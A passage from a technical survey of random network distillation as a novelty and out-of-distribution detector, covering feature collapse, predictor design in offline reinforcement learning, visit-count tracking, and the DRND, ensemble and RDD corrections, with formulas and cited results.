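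Training an encoder on labels can make it discard information that would reveal an unfamiliar input. If all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to tell one disease from another, so learning the labels does not require the encoder to represent that fact. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves an idealised version of this argument. It divides the input into class features and domain features, such as the look of an X-ray, and assumes that the two are independent. If every training image comes from one domain and the encoder keeps only the information it needs for the labels, its output contains no information about the domain features.

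Real training may not compress this much, and zero information within the training data does not determine how an encoder will respond to a foreign image. The same paper's experiments are more direct evidence, although they measure detection rather than the information itself. They used eleven datasets, each covering a single domain such as satellite images or tissue samples. The unfamiliar images came either from classes left out of training or from other domains.

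The next table gives the TNR at 95% TPR for nearest-neighbour detectors on different features, averaged over ten of the eleven datasets, excluding a set of rock photographs as an outlier. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image encoder pretrained without labels, and fine-tuning means training it further on the labelled dataset.

| Features | Unseen classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 20.3% | 99.1% |
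| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 38.1% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 35.6% | 74.2% |
| Frozen DINOv2, then fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 35.7% | 97.5% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 nearly doubled the detection rate for unseen classes, but the detector then missed a quarter of the images from other domains, including easy cases such as handwritten digits. The last row gives the results for two detectors used in sequence. The first flags images that are far from the training set in DINOv2's features, and the second checks the rest using the classifier's features. The combination kept most of the advantages of both but still missed almost two-thirds of the images from unseen classes.

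These detectors measure distances, so the percentages may not apply to RND. RND still has the same underlying limit, because no score computed from an embedding can recover information that the embedding lacks.

In a later paper, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured the collapse itself. They used the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the features really vary in:

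$$r=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr),$$

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, r is 4, however many features the encoder has. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes on six of eight datasets. On images of colon tissue it was 5.2. The two exceptions were photographs of rocks and of waste, where images in the same class can look very different. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2, its effective rank fell during training and it tended to miss more foreign images.

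*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a simpler check that requires some unfamiliar examples. Engineers can estimate how dense the training features are around each familiar and unfamiliar input, then plot the two sets of densities. If the sets do not overlap, none of those unfamiliar examples has collapsed onto the same features as a familiar one. Overlap does not prove collapse, because inputs with different features can have the same density.

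Collapse can also be partial, and then the scale of the features matters again. In 38 of 40 tests, foreign images differed more than familiar ones in the directions that the classifier barely used. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 in the main directions and 0.01 in another, and a foreign image is 0.1 from the average in that other direction. This difference is tiny compared with the ordinary variation among familiar images, but after normalisation it is 10 standard deviations. Normalising each feature separately may miss it if the direction is a mixture of many features. Whitening avoids this by rotating the features into uncorrelated directions and then scaling each direction to the same variance.

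*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) tested nearest-neighbour detectors on embeddings of computer code and found that whitening raised the best average AUROC only from 71.0% to 73.9%. Fine-tuning made little difference, with a best result of 73.5% compared with 73.9% for the original pretrained encoder. Yang and colleagues argue that whitening cannot repair a severe collapse. In practice, whitening needs a small constant to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and this constant also limits how much it can amplify a faint difference.

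One method trains the classifier to predict both the labels and the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. With the resulting ResNet-50 features, the share of foreign images that a nearest-neighbour detector missed fell by about 13 percentage points on average, and classification accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

However, keeping more information can also make detection worse. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that forcing an encoder to represent colour made it worse at detecting coloured digits after training on ordinary MNIST digits. Its explanation is that features irrelevant to the task may introduce misleading correlations. In the same experiments, training an encoder to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, but residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced it.

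General-purpose features can also miss differences that matter to a robot. In *ReAP* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies, DINOv2 features mainly grouped observations by how the task looked, so successful and failed attempts at the same task had similar features. A monitor using these features scored 0.635 on the study's main accuracy measure. Adding a feature extractor trained on examples of failure raised the score to 0.671, but many engineers choose RND because they have no such examples.

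## Effects of the predictor's size and design, tested in offline reinforcement learning

Even when the inputs are well scaled and the features are informative, the RND error depends on how the predictor learns. If the predictor is too weak to copy the target on familiar inputs, those inputs get high errors. If it generalises too well, it also copies the target on unfamiliar inputs, and they get low errors. Both faults make the errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but fixing them requires opposite changes to the predictor. The main dispute about these faults comes from offline reinforcement learning, where one team found that RND could not tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones and another found that it could.

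### Weak and over-general predictors

Both faults appear in a small example. The target is g(x) = x², the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the predictor can be a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. A cubic has one more coefficient than three points can determine, so after training it differs from the target by s(x³ − x), which is zero at all three training inputs. The value of s depends on the predictor's random start, and the table uses s = 0.1.

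| Predictor | RND error at −1, 0 and 1 | RND error at 0.8 | RND error at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.11, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.0007 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0008 | 5.8 |

The straight line fits the target so badly that the unfamiliar input 0.8 gets a much lower error than any familiar input, although the other unfamiliar input, 3, still gets a higher one. The quadratic predictor reproduces the target exactly, so it cannot detect any unfamiliar input. The cubic has zero error on the training inputs and a positive error on both unfamiliar ones. It is the largest of the three predictors and the best detector, so a larger predictor does not always generalise too well.

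The conservatism theorem limits how much the predictor can overgeneralise, because a better predictor can only remove error in excess of the posterior variance. Removing this excess helps on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs this excess may be most of what the detector relies on.

### Why offline learning penalises unfamiliar actions

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Most methods train a value network Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For a recorded step with reward r and next state s′, a common training label is

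$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers every possible action, including actions not recorded in s′. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that the network's values for unrecorded actions are guesses, and the maximum picks out guesses that are too high. Suppose the recorded actions in s′ are worth 10, but the network wrongly gives some unrecorded action a value of 50. With γ = 0.99, the label becomes r + 49.5 instead of r + 9.9, and later updates pass the error back to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the action, get a lower reward than expected and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't correct the error this way because it can't try the action.

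Their remedy is exploration in reverse: the agent subtracts a novelty bonus b instead of adding it. Subtracting it from the recorded reward would do almost nothing, because the recorded action is familiar and its bonus is close to zero. They therefore subtract the bonus from the value of the next action:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bigl(Q(s',a')-b(s',a')\bigr).$$

If the unrecorded action has a bonus of 45, its value drops from 50 to 5, and a recorded action again has the highest value. Training the policy with the same penalty teaches it to avoid such actions.

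The RND error can serve as b if both networks receive the state and the action together. Offline learning then relies on RND to detect unfamiliar actions. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) instead uses the error to imitate an expert when the recorded data contain no rewards. Its predictor trains on the expert's pairs of successive states, and a large error indicates that the learner has departed from the expert's behaviour.

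### A failed test and a repeat

Rezaeifar and colleagues needed unfamiliar actions to test RND in this role. Datasets don't label actions as unfamiliar, so they made their own in three ways: drawing random actions from the whole allowed range, adding Gaussian noise to recorded actions, and shuffling the recorded actions among the states. The data came from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour for offline learning. Their main example was walker2d-medium, in which a moderately skilled policy controls a simulated two-legged robot.

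The RND errors on all three kinds of artificial action looked much like the errors on recorded actions, and tests with two other simulated robots gave similar results. Rezaeifar and colleagues suspected that RND works better on images, because random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful features from them. They switched to a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses a state and action into 12 numbers, then reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. Its reconstruction error was mostly higher for artificial actions than for recorded ones, and it rose with the amount of noise.

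Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on walker2d-medium and got a very different result. RND separated random and noisy actions from recorded ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained value networks did. Their target and predictor had the same four-layer architecture.

To explain the disagreement, Nikulin and colleagues examined the code that the first team had released. The only difference they found was that its predictor had two layers fewer than its target. A predictor that small might not fit the target even on recorded actions, and its errors would then be high for every kind of action, which would account for the failed test. But the first paper does not list the RND settings behind its histograms, so they could not confirm that the published runs used the small predictor. They also report no run with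 a smaller predictor, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The repeat left out the shuffled actions, which should be the hardest to detect. Each is an ordinary action for the robot in some other state, and only the combination of state and action is unfamiliar. A score that ignored the state could still flag many random actions, but it would have the same distribution for shuffled actions as for recorded ones. The repeat is therefore good evidence that RND can detect unusual actions for a simulated robot, but it does not show that RND can detect an ordinary action in the wrong state. Both teams used histograms and gave no AUROC, so we cannot tell how large the difference between their results was.

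### A score that separates actions but cannot guide a policy

Nikulin and colleagues then added the RND penalty to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method that trains a policy together with value networks. The resulting agent did worse than both an ensemble method and CQL, a common method without an ensemble. Because the RND error had separated the actions well, they looked for a fault in how the policy uses that error.

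A detector only needs scores in the right order. A policy trained by gradient descent also needs the slope of the score, because the slope determines how training changes its actions. Suppose the recorded action is 0 and the score for an action a is

$$b(a)=1-e^{-50a^2}.$$

This score is 0 for the recorded action and above 0.98 for every action more than 0.3 away, so a threshold can perfectly separate the recorded action from those actions. However, the slope at a = 1 is about 10⁻²⁰, so a policy that starts there gets practically no signal about which way to move. The score b(a) = a² ranks all actions in the same order, but its slope at a = 1 is 2.

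To isolate this problem, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value networks and trained the policy only to lower the RND error and keep some randomness in its actions. Recorded actions have the lowest errors, so a policy that succeeded would imitate them. They tested this on the medium datasets of three simulated robots, with three random seeds each. They kept the predictor's design fixed and varied the target's conditioning, which is the way it combines the state with the action.

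The simplest kind of conditioning is concatenation, which joins the state and the action into one list. The first layer then computes

$$W_s s+W_a a+d .$$

The state shifts this sum, but a given change in the action always changes the sum by the same amount, whatever the state is. Later layers can make the response depend on the state, but only indirectly. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) also lets the state multiply the features h that the network computes from the action:

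$$h'=m(s)\odot h+c(s).$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m(s) and c(s) are lists computed from the state. For example, if h = (2, 3), a state with m = (0.5, −1) and c = (1, 1) produces (2, −2). The same action can produce very different features in another state.

With every target design except FiLM, the RND error stayed much higher on the policy's actions than on recorded actions, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones during training. With the FiLM target, the policy lowered the error and learned to imitate the recorded behaviour.

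A small artificial problem with four states and two-dimensional actions suggests why. The recorded actions for each state filled a square in a different corner of the action space. Following the direction that lowered the error led to the right corner from anywhere with FiLM, but only from nearby with concatenation, where that direction was erratic. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in larger problems, but do not treat this result as proof. In a wider comparison, targets with bilinear layers throughout, which multiply state and action values together directly, worked about as well as FiLM but needed much more computation.

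A runtime monitor with a fixed threshold doesn't use the slope, so this fault need not make it a worse detector. But the fault makes the evidence from offline learning harder to interpret, because an agent can perform badly even when its RND penalty separates familiar from unfamiliar actions well.

### The predictor's design and the results of SAC-RND

The finished agent, SAC-RND, uses a FiLM target. To choose a predictor for it, Nikulin and colleagues compared four kinds of conditioning in the predictor's first layer. Besides concatenation, bilinear layers and FiLM, they tried gating, which limits the size of the state's features and the action's features before multiplying them. They trained agents on six datasets with three seeds each. D4RL scores put a random policy at about 0 and an expert at about 100. Two of the datasets, called medium-expert, mix moderately skilled and expert behaviour,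 and the last two columns separate them from the rest:

| Predictor | All six datasets | Two medium-expert datasets | Other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 89.6 | 78.8 | 95.1 |
| Gating | 67.3 | 71.8 | 65.2 |
| Bilinear | 99.9 | 109.6 | 95.1 |
| FiLM | 95.0 | 106.4 | 89.4 |

Bilinear conditioning had the best average, and the team adopted it. Its ten-point lead over concatenation comes entirely from the two medium-expert datasets. Gating was clearly worst overall. These scores measure how well the robots moved, so we cannot tell from them whether the gating predictor underfitted, overgeneralised or merely gave the policy poor gradients.

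Jeong and colleagues compared similar designs on two-dimensional shapes and preferred FiLM, whose errors followed curved shapes best. Their bilinear predictor produced abrupt and often unstable patterns. The two comparisons are hard to combine because their inputs had no separate state and action, and each network conditioned the input on itself. They also describe SAC-RND as using FiLM in the predictor, but it uses FiLM in the target and a bilinear layer in the predictor.

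SAC-RND averaged a score of 85.2 over 18 locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC, a method with up to 50 value networks. CQL averaged 73.6 and plain SAC 16.2. SAC-RND took about 20 minutes to run one million training updates, while an ensemble of 500 value networks took about seven hours. The improvement over plain SAC is strong evidence that the RND error can keep a policy close to its data.

The results are weaker evidence that the error has a dependable scale, because Nikulin and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each dataset, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 25. Differences in the rewards explain some of that range. The researchers estimate that an engineer would have to try out at least five trained policies to get satisfactory results on all the datasets, which is a drawback when the reason for learning offline is that trying out policies is dangerous or expensive.

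Results were also less stable on harder tasks. SAC-RND averaged 76.6 across six maze datasets, but on one of them it scored 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7 across seeds. Jeong and colleagues, who take their comparison figures from earlier papers, list an average of 61.0 for SAC with an RND penalty on mazes with the same names.

### How large the predictor should be

The published advice on the predictor's size conflicts. Burda et al. and Ciosek et al. gave the predictor more layers than the target, which helps it fit the target, as the concentration theorem requires. Nikulin et al. agree that the predictor should not be smaller than the target, but they added no extra layers. They had found that larger predictors sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs too, though they give no figures for this.

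They point out that their inputs were low-dimensional states and actions, while Burda and colleagues worked with images. A walker2d input has only 23 numbers, 17 for the state and 6 for the action, and the dataset contains about a million steps. As with small embeddings, so much data in so few dimensions can determine a random function even in places the robot never visited. Training on images leaves many more directions undetermined.

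This explanation is plausible, but a large predictor can still fail on images. Choi and Chung's predictor was larger than its target and failed on photographs of house numbers. They did not test a smaller predictor, so it is unclear whether the extra layers contributed to the failure.

Training length can have much the same effect as size. In the wide-network limit, the error on the training inputs splits into independent patterns, and the i-th pattern shrinks as

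$$e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

over a training time t. The rates λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel on the training inputs. At t = 1, a pattern with a rate of 10 has shrunk to 0.005% of its starting size, while one with a rate of 0.1 is still at 90%. The second pattern needs 100 times as much training to shrink as far. A large predictor that stops training too early can therefore behave like a weak one.

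An engineer can check for these faults by dividing the predictor's error by the variance of the target's outputs, which is the error of a predictor that always gives the target's average output. If the ratio is close to 1 on the training inputs, the predictor has learned very little and needs more layers or more training. If the ratio is low on the training inputs but high on new inputs of the same kind, the predictor has memorised its data, as Cottier's did with CIFAR-10. If the ratio is also low on inputs the engineer has deliberately altered, the predictor overgeneralises, at least for that kind of alteration. For robots, shuffling the actions is a useful alteration because it tests whether the score depends on the state.

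No published experiment seems to have varied only the predictor's depth, with an ordinary random target, and measured how well the error separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In exploration, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) argues that apparently minor decisions about the random target and the optimisation can substantially change how well the novelty signal works.

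### Limiting overgeneralisation through the target

Jeong and colleagues argue that overgeneralisation comes from the target and the predictor together, so changing the predictor alone may not be enough. They analyse wide networks whose training includes a penalty of strength λ on large changes. As before, the error on the training inputs splits into patterns, and the contribution of the i-th pattern is proportional to

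$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2 q_i .$$

Here λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, and qᵢ is how much the target varies along it. With λ = 1, 0.01% of the target's variation along a pattern remains as error if λᵢ = 99, and 83% remains if λᵢ = 0.1. If the target varies almost entirely along easily learned patterns, hardly any error remains. Jeong and colleagues expect this in ordinary RND, because a target with the same architecture as the predictor tends to vary along patterns that the predictor learns easily.

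This formula describes the error on training inputs, where a detector needs the error to be low, so it more directly explains underfitting. Applying it to unfamiliar inputs assumes that the error follows the same patterns there.

The case for their alternative target, made of random cosine waves, is clearer from the conservatism theorem. The engineer chooses a length scale α for the waves, and the correlation between the target's outputs at two inputs a distance d apart is

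$$e^{-d^2/(2\alpha^2)} .$$

At a distance of 1, the correlation is 0.61 when α = 1 and 0.0003 when α = 0.25. With a single training input at that distance, the posterior variance is 0.63 times the target's variance when α = 1 and almost equal to the target's variance when α = 0.25. The posterior variance is a lower bound on the average error for a predictor of any size.

Jeong and colleagues tested predictors with hidden layers of 32 to 256 units on two-dimensional data. The regions of high and low error stayed much the same. They used only the cosine target, so the test does not show whether wider predictors overgeneralise with an ordinary random target. They also did not vary the number of layers, whose effect the earlier teams disagreed about.

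In offline learning, replacing the random network with cosine waves raised the average score on the 18 locomotion datasets from 82.5 to 87.8, and the average on the six mazes from 61.0 to 76.6. Jeong and colleagues tuned the length scale and the penalty weight for each dataset. A simple rule for the length scale worked nearly as well. Half the median distance between training inputs matched the best tuned value on 10 of 17 datasets, and also trying a third and a fifth of the median gave a match on all 17. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) also improved on plain RND offline by using several random targets.

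A short length scale makes overgeneralisation less likely but increases false alarms from noise. Suppose q of the input values are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Two observations of the same situation then have an average correlation of

$$\left(1+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-q/2}$$

in the target's outputs. With ten noisy values and σ = 0.1, this is 0.68 when α = 0.5 but only 0.004 when α = 0.1. In the second case, noise can keep the error high on familiar situations, as it can with television static. If the engineer knows which inputs are noisy, a longer length scale for those inputs avoids the problem.

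A target can also be a trained network. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) compared random and trained targets for penalising a language model's unusual answers to school mathematics problems. The language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model (a network trained to score answers) picked one. With more answers to choose from, the reward model more often picked unusual answers that it had overrated, much as an offline agent overrates unrecorded actions. Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on typical answers and lowered the score of any answer on which the predictor's error was large.

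With 512 answers and no penalty, 71.2% of the picks were correct. At the best of five penalty weights, a random target raised this to 74.9%, and a target made from the reward model's internal features raised it to 81.0%. The comparison suggests that a random target can miss differences between answers that matter to the reward model, even with a predictor trained for the purpose. However, the experiment did not measure how well either error separated typical from unusual answers.

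## Tracking visit counts, and corrections by ensembles and moments

Most of the offline experiments tested the RND error indirectly, by how well an agent performed. Exploration allows a more direct check, because a simulator can count how often an agent has visited each state. If the error measures novelty, it should be lower for states with more visits and similar for states with the same number.

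### How closely the error follows the counts

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in a simulated 42 × 42 grid. The agent saw its position as an 84 × 84-pixel image, while the researchers recorded the true number of visits, n, to each cell. After 100,000 steps, they plotted each method's bonus against 1/√n, the theoretically recommended bonus when there are few enough states to count.

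RND's bonus was generally higher for cells with fewer visits. RND did better than PixelCNN, a probability model of images, which gave the same bonus to cells with one visit and cells with 25. But RND's bonuses varied widely, and for cells with many visits they fell faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. The researchers' own method, the coin flip network (CFN), followed the counts much more closely.

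A simple case shows why the RND error can fall so fast. Suppose each visit triggers one training step, which cuts the predictor's error for that state by 10% and leaves other states alone. After n visits, the squared error is 0.81ⁿ times its starting value, which is 43% after 4 visits and 0.5% after 25. The bonus 1/√n falls more slowly, to 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.2 after 25. The speed at which the error falls also depends on the learning rate. If training continues until the predictor fits the target perfectly, the error is zero for every visited state, whether the agent went there once or a thousand times.

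The steep fall does little harm to a detector, which only needs to rank states correctly. The wide variation is worse because it can give a common state a higher score than a rare one.

This comparison also omits the inputs that matter most to a detector, those that were not in its training data, because the plot covers only visited states. Such inputs all have a count of zero, so counts cannot be used to rank them. A score could follow the plotted counts perfectly and still be low for an input unlike anything in training.

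### Game scores as evidence

RND became well known for helping an agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how much of such success comes from the bonus. They combined several bonuses with the same learning agent, trained it on 200 million frames per game, and averaged five runs.

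In tests by Ali Taïga and colleagues, an older method that estimates visit counts scored about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and recent bonuses, including RND, did little or no better. Results on this game also did not predict results on other games that are hard to explore. On five of six hard games, the bonuses did about as well as taking a random action from time to time. The tests left out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used with RND, so they do not contradict the original RND score. They do suggest that much of that score came from the rest of the agent.

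The count experiment shows more directly that a good game score does not mean the counts are accurate. CFN followed the counts much better than RND did, yet agents using the two bonuses performed about equally well in the grid when their actions had predictable effects, and similarly on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge. CFN did better than RND when Lobel and colleagues made the effects of actions more random, and also on four of five tasks with a simulated ant or hand, so better counts can help an agent.

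A game score can also hide bonuses that are too low, because the agent may never visit a new state with such a bonus, and the researchers may never notice. A detector that relied on the same bonus would fail to flag that state as unfamiliar.

### Bonus inconsistency

Yang and colleagues, who invented distributional random network distillation (DRND), use the term "bonus inconsistency" for two faults in RND. Before training, all inputs are equally new, but their errors differ because the networks are random. After training, the errors do not match how often each input occurred.

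They measured both faults on states in a two-dimensional square, using 100 randomly chosen sets of training data. To compare scores with an ideal pattern, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are two lists of scores, each scaled to add up to 1, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the lists are identical. Before training, the ideal is the same score everywhere, and RND's average divergence from it was 0.0377. After training, the ideal is 1/√n, and RND's divergence was 0.0946.

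The first fault can persist after training. In the wide-network theory, training does not change the error at an input that the neural tangent kernel treats as unrelated to the training data, so differences between the starting errors remain in the scores of unfamiliar inputs. If a type of image starts with a low error because its pixel values are small, the trained detector may miss it.

### How DRND works

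DRND replaces the single target with several and adds a term that estimates the visit count. (SVD-RND also has several targets, but gives each level of blur its own.) For a network with one output head, the steps are:

1. Create N random target networks g₁, …, g_N and keep them fixed. Yang and colleagues used ten.
2. Each time an input x occurs in training, pick one target at random and train the predictor u to match its output.
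3. To score an input, run it through all the targets and calculate the mean and variance of their outputs:

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(x),\qquad v(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(x)^2-\mu(x)^2 .$$

4. Combine the predictor's squared distance from the mean with the count term:

$$b(x)=\alpha\,\bigl(u(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2+(1-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{u(x)^2-\mu(x)^2}{v(x)}} .$$

The first term had the larger weight (α = 0.9), but during training it shrank to about a hundredth of the second term and ended up contributing less than a tenth of the score.

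The count term relies on the fact that averages become less variable as they include more draws. Suppose x has occurred n times, and the predictor's output at x can change without affecting other inputs. The output that minimises the squared loss is the average of the n labels. Each label is an independent draw with mean μ and variance v, so their average has mean μ and variance v/n. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, which gives

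$$\mathbb{E}[u^2]=\mu^2+\frac{v}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{u^2-\mu^2}{v}\right]=\frac{1}{n}.$$

For an input that has occurred 25 times, the expected value is 0.04. Its square root is 0.2, which matches the count-based bonus 1/√25.

CFN uses the same principle with simpler labels. It gives each visit a fresh list of random +1s and −1s, which have mean 0 and variance 1, so the average squared output estimates 1/n directly.

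### Where the count estimate breaks down

A single estimate can be far from 1/n. Suppose there are two targets, whose outputs at x are −1 and 3, so that μ = 1 and v = 4. If 13 of the 25 labels are 3 and the other 12 are −1, the predictor's output is 1.08 and the estimate is 0.042, close to the correct 0.04. If only 12 labels are 3, the output is 0.92 and the estimate is −0.038. A negative number has no real square root, so the program has to replace a negative estimate before taking the root. In this example the estimate is negative half the time, and its standard deviation is 0.21, about five times the correct value.

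The trouble comes from the way the numerator splits:

$$u^2-\mu^2=(u-\mu)^2+2\mu\,(u-\mu).$$

The first part contains the information about the count. The second part averages to zero, but it adds noise and causes the negative values. With ten targets, μ² is typically about a ninth of v. The noise is then about 3.6 times the true value of 1/n at 25 visits, and 33 times at 2,500 visits. Yang and colleagues regard the count term as more reliable at high counts because its variance goes to zero, but 1/n shrinks faster than the noise. Averaging over output heads reduces the noise, as it does for ordinary RND. With the 32 heads Yang and colleagues used offline, the noise at 25 visits is about 64% of the true value.

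The derivation also assumes that the predictor can store a separate average for each input. But a neural network shares its weights across inputs, so training on one input changes the outputs for others. This sharing is partly useful, because a camera almost never records the same frame twice, so nearly all exact counts would be one. However, the estimate then measures some mixture of counts over similar inputs, and the network determines which inputs are similar.

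Ordinary training may not produce an equal average of the labels either. If each visit moves the output 10% of the way to the newest label, older labels gradually lose influence. The output's variance settles at 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, of v. The estimate therefore levels off at the value for 19 visits, and the detector cannot distinguish an input seen 100 times from one seen 10,000 times.

For an unfamiliar input, n is zero and the formula for 1/n does not apply, so the score depends on how the predictor generalises. Lobel and colleagues found that CFN's bonus is often close to zero for states very different from its training data, which would be a serious flaw in a detector. They fixed this by adding a frozen random network to CFN's output, scaled so that a new state starts with an estimated count of about one.

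DRND gets a similar starting value from its predictor's random initialisation. If the predictor and targets have the same starting distribution, the expected value of u² − μ² equals that of v before training, which corresponds to a count of one. But if training brings the predictor's output at an unfamiliar input close to μ(x), both terms of the score approach zero, and DRND can miss the input in the same way as plain RND.

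### What the extra targets change

Yang and colleagues analysed the first term for linear networks. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the expected distance before training is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma^2\,\|x\|^2 .$$

Before training, using ten targets instead of one reduces the expected first term of the score from 2σ²‖x‖² to 1.1σ²‖x‖². The absolute difference between two inputs shrinks too, but their ratio does not change, so an input twice as long still has four times the expected value, however many targets there are. The ratio is also unchanged after training in the wide-network limit, averaged over the random choice of labels. The expected first term is then (1 + 1/N)V(x) with N targets, compared with 2V(x) for plain RND, where V(x) is the ensemble variance. Adding targets therefore does not help detect unfamiliar inputs for which V(x)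 is low.

Unlike the other term, the count term does not change with input scale in ReLU networks without biases, because multiplying the input by c multiplies both u² − μ² and v by c², and the factor cancels. Low contrast alone therefore doesn't lower the count term of an unfamiliar image. However, a darkened copy of a familiar image gets the same count term as the original, even if the change of light matters to the task. Neither term can distinguish two inputs that an encoder has mapped to the same features.

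In the two-dimensional test, DRND came closer to both ideals. The last three rows of this table come from a run that examined its terms separately:

| Score | Divergence from equal scores, before training | Divergence from 1/√n, after training |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.0377 | 0.0946 |
| DRND | 0.0070 | 0.0476 |
| First term only | 0.0070 | 0.0703 |
| Count term only | 0.0104 | 0.0396 |
| Both terms | 0.0067 | 0.0524 |

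The improvement before training is larger than the linear analysis can explain, because scaling every score by the same factor does not change the divergence. The networks in this example were nonlinear, and the predictor had three layers while the targets had two. After training, the count term alone matched the visit counts better than the full score did.

Another test used 100 types of input, with type i occurring i times. DRND's scores tracked these counts more closely than RND's did. But the inputs were one-hot vectors, so different types had no features in common. This is the easiest case for the derivation, and the result is weak evidence of how well the scores would track counts for camera images.

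DRND also got the highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge and two other Atari games, averaged over five runs. The comparison with CFN on these games was incomplete because Yang and colleagues used only CFN's basic formula, without its special sampling of rare states.

In offline learning, they report an average of 86.0 on the 18 locomotion datasets and 76.0 on the six mazes. Their figures for plain RND, 82.6 and 60.9, come from a later paper by the developers of SAC-RND, who had originally reported 85.2 and 76.6. Compared with the original numbers, DRND is slightly better on locomotion and slightly worse on the mazes, so the offline results are weak evidence that its scores are better.

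### Averaging over independent pairs

Ciosek and colleagues correct a different fault. Their practical method trains B separate predictors, each with its own random target, and averages the squared errors. It then adds a multiple β of their spread:

$$\bar e(x)+\beta\,s(x),\qquad \bar e(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e_i(x),\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(e_i(x)-\bar e(x)\bigr)^2}.$$

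Here eᵢ(x) is the squared error of pair i. Suppose three pairs give an unfamiliar input errors of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.90. A detector with only the first pair would probably classify the input as familiar. The average is 0.47 and the spread is 0.36, so with β = 1 the score is 0.83. A familiar input with errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 scores 0.038.

This method squares the errors before averaging them, whereas DRND's first term averages the targets before measuring the distance. Averaging squared errors preserves the conservatism guarantee that the expected score is at least the posterior variance s² (the Bayesian variance, not the spread s(x) above). The mean of N independent targets varies less than a single target, so the lower bound for DRND's first term is only s²/N. With ten targets, the lower bound is a tenth as large, although the actual error need not fall that far because the predictor's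 random start also contributes to it.

Averaging reduces the noise from the random draw but requires training B predictors instead of one. It does not make the scores follow visit counts. If every pair fits its training data perfectly, the average and spread of the errors are zero on all visited states, however often each was visited. Cottier used five pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, and the errors for familiar and unfamiliar photographs still overlapped.

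The spread term makes the estimate more cautious, but in theory it barely changes how inputs are ranked. In the wide-network limit, the standard deviation of a single-headed pair's squared error is 1.41 times its mean for every input, so adding the spread raises high and low scores by roughly the same percentage. The spread could improve the ranking in ordinary networks if the pairs disagree more than this on unfamiliar inputs. Input scale remains a problem, because lower contrast reduces both the average and the spread. Pairs that all use the same encoder also share its blind spots.

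### Random distribution distillation

Another correction keeps a single random target but adds noise to its output. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called random distribution distillation (RDD). Each label is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with variance σ² and a mean μ(x) that comes from a fixed network. All four inventors of DRND also worked on RDD.

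After n visits, the average label has variance σ²/n, so the count estimate is

$$z(x)=\frac{\bigl(u(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[z(x)]=\frac{1}{n}.$$

This keeps the informative part of DRND's numerator and drops the part that averages to zero, so the estimate is never negative. For one output head and 25 visits, its standard deviation is 0.057, compared with about 0.145 for DRND with ten targets. The same fix would work in DRND, because dividing the first term of its score by v also gives an estimate of 1/n. In practice, Fang and colleagues use the same σ for all inputs and take the squared distance, averaged over heads, as the bonus.

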